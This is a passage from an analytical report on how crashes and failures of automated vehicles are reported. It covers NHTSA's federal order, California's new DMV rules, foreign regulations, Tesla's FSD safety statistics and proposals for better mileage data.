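- replace phrases such as "minor damage" with coded types of damage.

The consumer group Consumer Reports also supported renewal in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) and objected to redacting narratives, which can show how a crash happened. Marsh (2026), the head of a company called Robo Shepherd, proposed standard definitions, categories and metrics in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*.

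The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to remove Level 2 systems from the order, stop requiring reports of damage below $1,000, and shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five. It argued that carmakers have to review every crash they hear about to find the few they must report, and that this work grows as Level 2 systems spread. About half of new vehicles in model year 2025 offered hands-on steering assistance with adaptive cruise control.

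NHTSA published its reply on 26 May 2026 and kept the order as it was:

| Request | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|
| Add mileage | This would change the order's focus and add to the burden; NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates |
| Add near-misses | This would add to the burden |
| Drop Level 2 systems | Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations |
| Shorten the 30-second window | The window allows for handovers and for drivers who are confused about the mode; changing it could make trends hard to compare |
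| Limit redactions | Federal law protects confidential information; NHTSA will keep reviewing companies' claims |
| Verify reports independently | This would delay reports, and NHTSA checks them against police reports, complaints and news stories |
| Make the database easier for researchers | Research is not the order's main purpose, but NHTSA will consider better ways to present the data |

NHTSA described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and said it was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. IIHS and the Alliance agree that counts without mileage cannot support a comparison. IIHS concludes that NHTSA should collect the mileage, while the Alliance treats the lack of it as a reason to doubt the data's value.

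NHTSA's position is reasonable for some defects. A single narrative describing a robotaxi driving around a lowered railway barrier would justify an investigation whatever the fleet's mileage. Mileage matters more when a problem shows up only as a change in frequency. If a company's reports of rear-end crashes rise from 20 a month to 40, the cause could be a faulty software update or a fleet that has doubled. NHTSA can ask the company which it is, but only after someone notices the rise and decides it is worth asking about.

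The burden argument is much stronger for near-misses than for mileage. NHTSA estimates that the order costs companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version:

| Type of report | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes, within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving system crashes, within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving system crashes, monthly | 2,615 |
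| Updates | 445 |

NHTSA assumes that each report takes two hours. If monthly mileage returns took as long, its 67 expected respondents with automated driving systems would spend about 1,600 more hours a year on reporting, which would raise the present total by 8 percent. The first returns would probably take longer, but automated fleets already log their miles. Mileage would be harder to report for Level 2 systems, because a carmaker would need to know how far its customers drive with the feature on, and some older cars cannot transmit that.

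Reporting near-crashes could take far more time. The 100-Car Study recorded about 11 near-crashes for every crash. If automated vehicles had the same ratio, which is unknown, the 5,425 crashes that NHTSA expects each year would come with about 60,000 near-crashes. At two hours each, reporting them would take six times as long as all current reporting. Companies could reduce that time by sending data automatically, but they and NHTSA would first need to agree on what counts as a near-crash.

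The 30-second engagement window is long enough for a driver at 70 mph to cover more than half a mile, so some of the crashes in the files have little to do with the automation. A five-second window would exclude some crashes that do involve it. If a Level 2 system drifted out of its lane and the driver took over, lost control and crashed eight seconds later, the carmaker would not have to report the crash. IIHS's suggestion to record what was engaged just before impact would deal with both problems, since NHTSA could keep the wide window and researchers could filter the results.

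The Alliance supported its five-second proposal with a rule that it attributed to the European Union, but the text comes from United Nations Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance. Carmakers must notify the authority that approved the vehicle of any safety-critical occurrence they learn of if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The rule supports the shorter window, but it weakens the Alliance's case for ending Level 2 reports because it requires them.

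### A rule to replace the order

The order's reporting duty lasts three years from its issue on 24 April 2025, so it will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA said it was planning a regulation (RIN 2127-AM63) to write the order into federal rules. The rulemaking would address another of the Alliance's objections, that a duty covering most new cars should go through the normal process of public proposal and comment. It would also give IIHS another chance to ask for mileage data, since NHTSA turned down many proposals on the ground that they would change the order's scope.

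In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme whose participants would share information about their operations, including mileage. The programme would leave out companies that preferred not to share, which could include those with the worst records.

The planned rule will also affect the states. NHTSA told commenters that one principle of its policy on automated vehicles is to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and the Alliance wants a national data system that bars states from requiring separate reports. California, however, has moved toward its own requirements.

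### California replaces disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ended this requirement with new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagements often happen for routine or precautionary reasons, and that the department no longer considers them the most meaningful measure of safety. Companies had made the same argument in their comments.

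The new reports depend on the permit a company holds. A company first tests with a driver, then without one, and can then apply for a deployment permit, which allows it to offer its vehicles to the public. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the schedule:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Federal timetable | Federal timetable | Federal timetable |
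| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

Collision reporting began immediately. Companies had 120 days to prepare for the other reports, so monthly reporting started on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. A company with nothing to report in a category generally has to tell the department so. NHTSA dropped a similar requirement from the federal order in 2025 to save time, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a company with no crashes from one that failed to file.

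#### System failures

A company must report any system malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving and leads a test driver to take over. The company gives the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause, such as software, hardware, weather or another road user. It does not have to report when a driver takes over out of caution.

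The new counts should leave out many of the trivial events that made disengagement counts too broad, but the company now has to decide whether a takeover followed a failure. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system misjudged a pedestrian without reporting any fault. If an attentive operator had taken over in time, Uber could have called the takeover either a response to a failure or a precaution. California DMV's January 2026 draft rules, *Express Terms* (2026), define failures to include situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which would support calling it a response to a failure. The new counts could still be too narrow if companies read the definition strictly.

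#### Immobilisations

Immobilisation reports cover driverless vehicles that get stuck. Under the rules, it matters whether someone had to intervene by driving the vehicle manually, or remotely if it has no controls. Each report from a commercial fleet gives the time, the vehicle identification number, the road's speed limit and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locate the vehicle to within about 11 metres.

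A stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance without hitting anything. If a software fault stopped a whole fleet in California, as one did to Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan, the company would have to report every stranded vehicle, but the federal order would cover only resulting crashes.

#### Braking events

A braking event has to meet four conditions:

- The vehicle is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.
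- It brakes at more than 5 m/s².
- It does so for at least half a second.
- It loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph).

A car braking at just over 5 m/s² has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to qualify, because half a second removes only about 2.5 m/s. At 6 m/s², half a second is enough. The department explained that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads, and that a looser definition would have included harmless or even sensible manoeuvres. The speed limit condition excludes most streets in San Francisco.

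For each event, the company reports the location, the vehicle, the loss of speed, the strongest braking, the distance and closing speed to the object ahead, and what kind of object the software recognised. The department dropped an earlier requirement to explain the cause of each event because companies would have had to review the recordings by hand. Without that review, a false alarm can look like good driving, because the report will list a pedestrian even if the software braked for a drifting plastic bag that it mistook for one.

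Braking events may be most useful when a company applies for a permit, because crash counts give almost no information about safety at that stage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A fleet as safe as the human drivers in the IIHS study would average about 0.2 police-reportable crashes over 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, having no crashes over that distance shows only that the true rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. Applicants therefore have to submit a year of data on braking events and on system failures or immobilisations, along with their crash reports and a description of their safety case.

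Companies stop reporting braking events for vehicles that operate under a deployment permit. Waymo's paid service, the largest robotaxi fleet in the state, has such a permit, so the braking data will mostly cover smaller fleets and vehicles still in testing. Even for those fleets, the link between hard braking and crashes is uncertain.

#### Mileage and collisions

The mileage reports fill part of the gap in the federal order. Under the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, a company with a deployment permit reports how far each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads each quarter. Makers of privately owned automated cars report only total mileage, and can leave out the time, place and vehicle number when they report failures. The rule does not require mileage by street or district, so an analyst could calculate a crash rate for a company's California fleet but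 could not match it to the neighbourhoods where the cars drove. It also does not require separate mileage for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which an analyst would need to calculate a rate for the braking events.

Robotaxi companies also answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged.

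Companies must send the department the full federal report on every reportable crash in California, including any confidential passages, which federal law prevents NHTSA from sharing with states. If the federal government rescinds the order, the June 2025 requirements will continue to apply in California.

California's new collision reporting rule covers commercial service as well as testing, and the department can ask for camera footage and a record of the software's commands. But it uses the federal threshold, which excludes light bumps that other drivers cause, whereas the earlier rule for test vehicles covered any collision with property damage.

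Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Like a human driver's tickets, these notices create a record of violations, but they include only violations that officers see.

Routine reports can still omit incidents without a collision, such as when Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure. California can request details of any such incident, and can restrict a permit by road type, speed or weather without suspending it.

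### Reporting duties abroad

In countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, a manufacturer reports to the authority that approved the vehicle. There is no equivalent of NHTSA's public crash file at UN level. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, such as collisions with other road users.

The European Union has a separate regulation, 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers have to notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay and report within a month any that they need to remedy. They also file a yearly report giving occurrences per hour or kilometre of operation. European regulators therefore receive the normalised figures that NHTSA declined to collect, but they can't check the manufacturers' calculations as easily as they could with the raw mileage.

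Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of the duty on the government, requiring ministers to monitor the general performance of authorised automated vehicles and publish an annual report. The Act also creates independent inspectors to investigate incidents, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify safety information. It leaves later regulations to set much of the detail of what companies must report.

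China's national rules for road tests, in force since 2021, require a company to tell local authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages a vehicle. Cities can add their own conditions, so a company testing in several cities may have several sets of duties.

In the table, a dash means that the provisions described here do not cover the point.

| Jurisdiction | Crashes | Mileage | Near-misses | Component failures | Public access |
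|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Named companies, within five days or monthly | Not required | Not required | Safety defects, under separate law | Monthly files with redactions |
| California | Full federal reports | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment | Hard braking, in testing only | System failures and immobilisations | Companies can claim trade-secret protection |
| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Critical incidents | – | – | – | Reports go to the approval authority |
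| European Union, fully automated vehicles | Without delay if safety-critical | Within yearly rates | – | Some, such as failure to reach a safe stop | Reports go to authorities |
| Britain | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Annual government report |
| China, road tests | Serious crashes within 24 hours | – | – | – | – |

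## Which data are missing, and why?

Some of the data needed for a fair comparison do not exist, and companies keep some of the rest private. The largest gap concerns Level 2 driver assistance, which millions of people use. Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage and California collects mileage from automated fleets, but no US agency collects data on how many miles people drive with Level 2 systems switched on.

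### Miles driven with Level 2 assistance

Tesla has filed roughly 85 percent of the Level 2 crash reports under the federal order, covering nearly 4,000 crashes (Lambert 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Its count for July 2026 was a record 236, four of them fatal (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's record month*). These counts do not show whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other carmakers', because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with assistance on than anyone else's. Tesla's cars also report crashes to the company automatically, which not all rivals' cars can do (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*).

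Tesla publishes mileage for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's figures from early 2026: 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or 0.19 per million miles. With that many collisions, the margin of error from chance is only about 7 percent either way. Doubts about Tesla's safety claims therefore concern what it counts and what it compares the count with.

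Tesla's crash definition differs from those in the federal data:

| Count | A crash qualifies if | Automation counts if active within |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, major collisions | An airbag or another single-use restraint deploys in the Tesla | 5 seconds before |
| Tesla, minor collisions | Nothing deploys, but the Tesla's speed changes by at least 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds | 5 seconds before |
| Federal order, Level 2 | Someone dies or goes to hospital, any airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | 30 seconds before |
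| Federal order, robotaxis | Any of the above, a tow, or certain property damage | 30 seconds before |
| CISS, the federal sample of investigated crashes | At least one passenger vehicle needs towing | Not applicable |

Noah Goodall examined mismatched thresholds of this kind in *Comparability of Automated Vehicle Crash Databases* (2023). Tesla uses the federal triggers for event data recorders as its thresholds. These triggers often miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so a Tesla could kill a pedestrian without adding to either of the company's counts. Tesla may also receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

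Tesla's best-known claim compares FSD with a "U.S. average" that Tesla calculates from federal mileage for all vehicles and the estimated number of vehicles in CISS crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman objects that the CISS count includes many cars that were towed although no airbag deployed, so it covers milder crashes than Tesla's own count. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan statistician, recalculated Tesla's claim that cars using its assistance systems travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When he used airbag crashes on both sides, the figure fell to about three times as far, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Carrier Management (2026).

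Even three is probably too high an estimate of the software's contribution. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so Teslas are much more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot, its older system for highways, from the calculation and lowered the claim to seven times, but it kept the mismatch between airbags and tows. It also splits the national average between highways and other roads by assuming that the two rates differ as they do for manually driven Teslas, so the "U.S. average" for highways depends partly on Tesla's own data.

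A comparison within Tesla's fleet avoids most of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies that the company prepared to win approval in Europe, gives major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. It covers FSD only on cars with the company's newer computer:

| Road class | Manual driving, per million miles | FSD, per million miles | Difference | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles |
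|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower | 46% | 63% |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower | 10% | 11% |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower | 33% | 22% |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower | 11% | 4% |
| All roads | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% lower | 100% | 100% |

The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The last row overstates FSD's advantage because drivers use it more on highways, where crashes are rarer. If the manual cars had driven the same mix of roads as FSD, their rate would have been about 0.39, and FSD's rate would be 49 percent lower than theirs instead of 61 percent. This correction mattered much more for Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that controlling for freeway driving shrank a claimed 43 percent reduction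 in crash rate to 10 percent.

Tesla's fleet comparison controls for road class but no other driving condition. The company acknowledges that it cannot currently separate the mileage by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and that choice alone could produce a large gap in collision rates. Suppose people have 0.1 major collisions per million miles on quiet highways and 0.3 in heavy traffic, and drive half their manual miles in each, for an average of 0.2. If they drive 90 percent of their FSD miles on quiet highways, and the software makes no difference to safety, the FSD rate is 0.12, or 40 percent lower. Selection would have to be much stronger to explain the gap on arterial roads.

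The limit on time of day is surprising, since Tesla sorts the same collisions by date to test its statistical model. The reason may be that it stores mileage only as totals. Nobody outside the company can do the time-of-day analysis instead.

Tesla's other evidence is weaker. Automatic emergency braking activates 74 to 84 percent less often under FSD than in manual driving, but FSD does its own braking, so the emergency system would activate less often even if the two were equally safe. In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision "due to" FSD. At the North American rates for manual Teslas, a fleet would average about 1.6 major and minor collisions over that distance, and would have none about one time in five by chance. "Due to" may also exclude collisions that other drivers caused.

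### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can partly check Tesla's crash counts but cannot verify its mileage, because traffic counters do not detect whether automation is on. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a critic of the company, counts 950 federal reports of Tesla crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026. The growth rates in the post imply about 350 for the same months of 2025, close to the 382 major collisions that Tesla gives for January to October. This agreement is only roughly reassuring, because the federal reports should be noticeably more numerous, given that they also cover Autopilot and older cars and count automation use over a longer window before the crash.

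Because crashes have grown faster than miles, Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe. City driving also rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles, but at Tesla's 2025 rates that shift would raise the overall collision rate by only about 7 percent, too little to explain a large deterioration. A June 2025 revision of the federal form might explain some of it.

The circumstances of individual crashes are harder to check. Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports as confidential business information, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* relies on narratives to work out which vehicle struck the other and whether a reasonable person would have called the police, so nobody could apply its method to Tesla's reports. NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle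 identification number, which makes it hard to match a report to a police file.

Journalists have found a partial way round this. Lambert converts the time in a federal report to local time, then compares the time, city, car and outcome with news stories about fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal filings to report further cases in November. The method works mainly for deaths, because local papers seldom cover crashes in which an airbag went off but no one was seriously hurt. It also can't establish whether the software caused the crash.

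Tesla's robotaxis are a separate case because their operator must report them as automated driving systems. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period up to February, and Motorhead's total by the end of September is 43. Of these 43 crashes, 24 involved cars without a safety monitor, and cars operating that way had driven nearly 2 million miles. That is about 12 crashes per million miles (95 percent interval roughly 8 to 18), compared with about 5.6 for Waymo under the same reporting rules. The gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, but the two fleets drove in different places, and the calculation depends on a mileage figure that no regulator has published.

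In February, Fortune (2026) compared the robotaxi reports with Tesla's own figure for human drivers. This comparison makes the robotaxis look worse than they are, because the federal order covers scrapes too minor to meet Tesla's threshold of 8 km/h.

According to Motorhead, the robotaxi narratives also describe five crashes in which a remote employee was steering the car, yet Tesla marked the automation as "verified engaged" in all five. That answer may be correct under the 30-second rule, but an analyst using only that field would blame the software for a person's driving.

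### Human driving by hour, weather and driver

A robotaxi company can sort its miles by street, hour and rainfall. Police record these details when human drivers crash, but hardly anyone records them for miles driven without a crash. Analysts therefore cannot tell how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather as the fleet.

Permanent traffic counters record traffic by the hour, and a weather station may be close enough to show when it rained. But most local streets have neither. Connected cars could supply the hourly pattern, since an analyst needs only the share of driving at each hour and can take total mileage from official estimates. The result would still depend on how representative those cars are. If 24 percent of human miles are at night but the share in the connected sample is 20 percent, the human crash rate at night will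 look 20 percent too high, which would favour an automated fleet that often drives at night.

No roadside device measures whether a driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. How much this matters depends on how common the condition is. If drivers in some state cover a share m of all miles and account for a share c of crashes, the rate for everyone else is:

rate of other drivers = average rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

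Analysts could estimate a sober benchmark for deaths fairly well without knowing exactly how many miles drunk drivers cover. About 30 percent of US road deaths occur in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit. In NHTSA's last national roadside survey, in 2013 and 2014, about 1.5 percent of drivers on weekend nights were over the limit. If drunk drivers account for 30 percent of fatal crashes, other drivers' fatal crash rate per mile is 71 percent of the average when drunk drivers cover 1 percent of miles, and 72 percent when they cover 3 percent.

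Distraction is different because it is common. Suppose distracted drivers account for 30 percent of crashes. If they drive 10 percent of miles, attentive drivers crash 22 percent less often per mile than average, but if they drive 30 percent, attentive drivers crash at the average rate. Police often cannot tell whether a driver was distracted, so the share of crashes is uncertain too. Naturalistic studies such as SHRP 2 are the best source on this, but the SHRP 2 volunteers drove more than a decade ago and were too few to give a benchmark for one city.

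### Failures without a collision

An automated car can cause serious trouble without touching anything. The federal order requires a crash, and police do not fill in a crash form without one, so other people discovered the best-known Waymo cases of 2025 and 2026:

| Case | What or who recorded it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, September 2025 | A witness's video | NHTSA opened an investigation in October |
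| Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, from autumn 2025 | Cameras on the buses, which had recorded 19 cases by late November | Waymo recalled its software in December, and NTSB began an investigation in January 2026 |
| Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco, December 2025 | Residents' videos and city officials | Waymo paused its service |
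| Five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting | Local officials, in a news report of April 2026 | Senators Markey and Blumenthal cited the report to NHTSA |

The Austin school district had cameras on its buses to catch human drivers who passed illegally. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations by Waymo cars and known of none, so a national count would largely reflect where the cameras are. Even a complete count wouldn't give a violation rate, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met. Bus drivers' one-day tallies imply that human motorists illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year across the United States, but those tallies don't include how often motorists stopped correctly.

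The cameras also could not show why the cars failed. The NTSB's early findings on one Austin case from January 2026 were that the car had prompted a remote employee to check whether the bus had its signals on, and the employee had wrongly answered no. Investigators needed the company's records to learn this. In San Francisco, Waymo said that its cars can treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers.

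Tesla has similar evidence that the public cannot see. Nine former employees who labelled Tesla's video spoke to Reuters, and some described clips of FSD failing to stop for school buses or nearly hitting children. Reuters did not see the clips, and the employees saw only those that Tesla assigned to them, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

California's reports on immobilised vehicles would now cover a stall like the one in San Francisco, but not a car that drove past a school bus without stopping.

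### Why companies keep their logs

Masello and colleagues list customer privacy, business privacy, intellectual property, cost and ethics as reasons vehicle data are hard to get. They also dropped several public collections from their list because the web pages no longer worked or did not explain how to obtain the data. Scanlon notes that, for some technologies, only the developers have the information needed to evaluate them.

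Carmakers can reasonably cite trade secrecy to withhold some records, such as a complete log of tracked objects and planned paths, which could help a rival work out how the software behaves. That reason is weaker for a paragraph on how a crash happened, since other large carmakers publish theirs and still compete. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla's confidentiality claims.

Privacy is a stronger objection for data from private cars. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding, without proper consent. The companies sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to raise prices or refuse cover. The FTC's final order, from January 2026, imposed no fine but bars GM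 from giving such data to those agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also let drivers see and delete their data and, with some exceptions, get their express consent before collecting or sharing it.

The ban concerns consumer reporting agencies and does not stop a road agency from studying where cars brake hard. But consent will change the sample. If half the owners refuse, a data set that covered 4 percent of traffic would cover 2 percent, which is still enough on a busy road. The greater risk is that fast drivers refuse more often than careful ones after learning that insurers had used their data. The recorded rate of hard braking would then fall even if driving had not changed.

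Researchers who buy data also depend on the seller staying in business. Wejo, whose vehicle trajectories are used in much of the research on connected vehicles, became insolvent in 2023 after a merger that would have raised money fell through, and nobody could extend its data series. A city that had measured hard braking before rebuilding a junction would need another supplier for the "after" period. The new data would cover different makes of car and perhaps use a different threshold for hard braking, so the city could not separate the effect of the new junction from the change in data.

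### Proposed remedies

A trusted third party could hold data that competitors will not show each other. PARTS already does this for equipment lists and police reports. Carmakers could add the miles driven with Level 2 systems on and off, along with the time and road, which the third party could match to weather records. That would address the main weakness in Tesla's comparison. However, PARTS is voluntary, Tesla has not participated, and its published results combine manufacturers. A similar pool could show whether Level 2 assistance helps on average, but not whether one company's system is dangerous.

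Audited disclosure would apply to individual companies. Tesla already has some experience of it from the several months it spent checking its European submission with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. By Tesla's account, they verified which mode each collision belonged to, removed duplicates and compared the results with vehicle records. Such an audit makes invented or careless numbers much less likely, but it does not make a comparison fair, and the checked figures still lack weather and time of day. NHTSA has objected that verifying crash reports would delay them, but a yearly audit of mileage would not. The auditor's independence matters more, since a firm that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

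Bills pending in Congress would create a national repository for automated-vehicle safety data. Common definitions would spare researchers much of the work of reconciling state and federal reports. *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, calls for officials to have the information they need to monitor these vehicles. If the repository held only what the federal order collects now, it would still lack mileage data. If it also replaced state reporting, as carmakers want, it could end California's reports on mileage and immobilised cars and leave the public with less data than it has now.

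Standard mileage reports would be the cheapest improvement. The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, road type, operating conditions and incidents without a crash. This goes further than IIHS's request for mileage, which the agency has declined. A workable report could give 16 mileage totals a month for each county and software version, covering four road classes by day or night and in wet or dry weather. These totals would reveal individual journeys only in counties where very few cars drive, and a company could merge those counties.

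Waymo publishes its miles by map cell and has kept expanding, which weakens the objection companies may raise that such reports would reveal their business plans. A better objection is that many older Level 2 cars cannot transmit mileage. The rule could begin with cars that can, although the results would then describe only newer models.

Mileage reports would not remove the effect of drivers choosing when to use a Level 2 system. A carmaker could remove it by giving a new feature to a random half of eligible cars first and comparing the two groups' crashes over all the miles they drive, whether or not the feature is on. If drivers used the feature for 40 percent of their miles and it halved crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by about 20 percent. At the collision rate of manually driven Teslas, detecting that difference would take roughly 700 million miles in each group. Tesla's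 North American fleet drives 1.4 billion miles in about two weeks, although only some of its cars can run the newest software.
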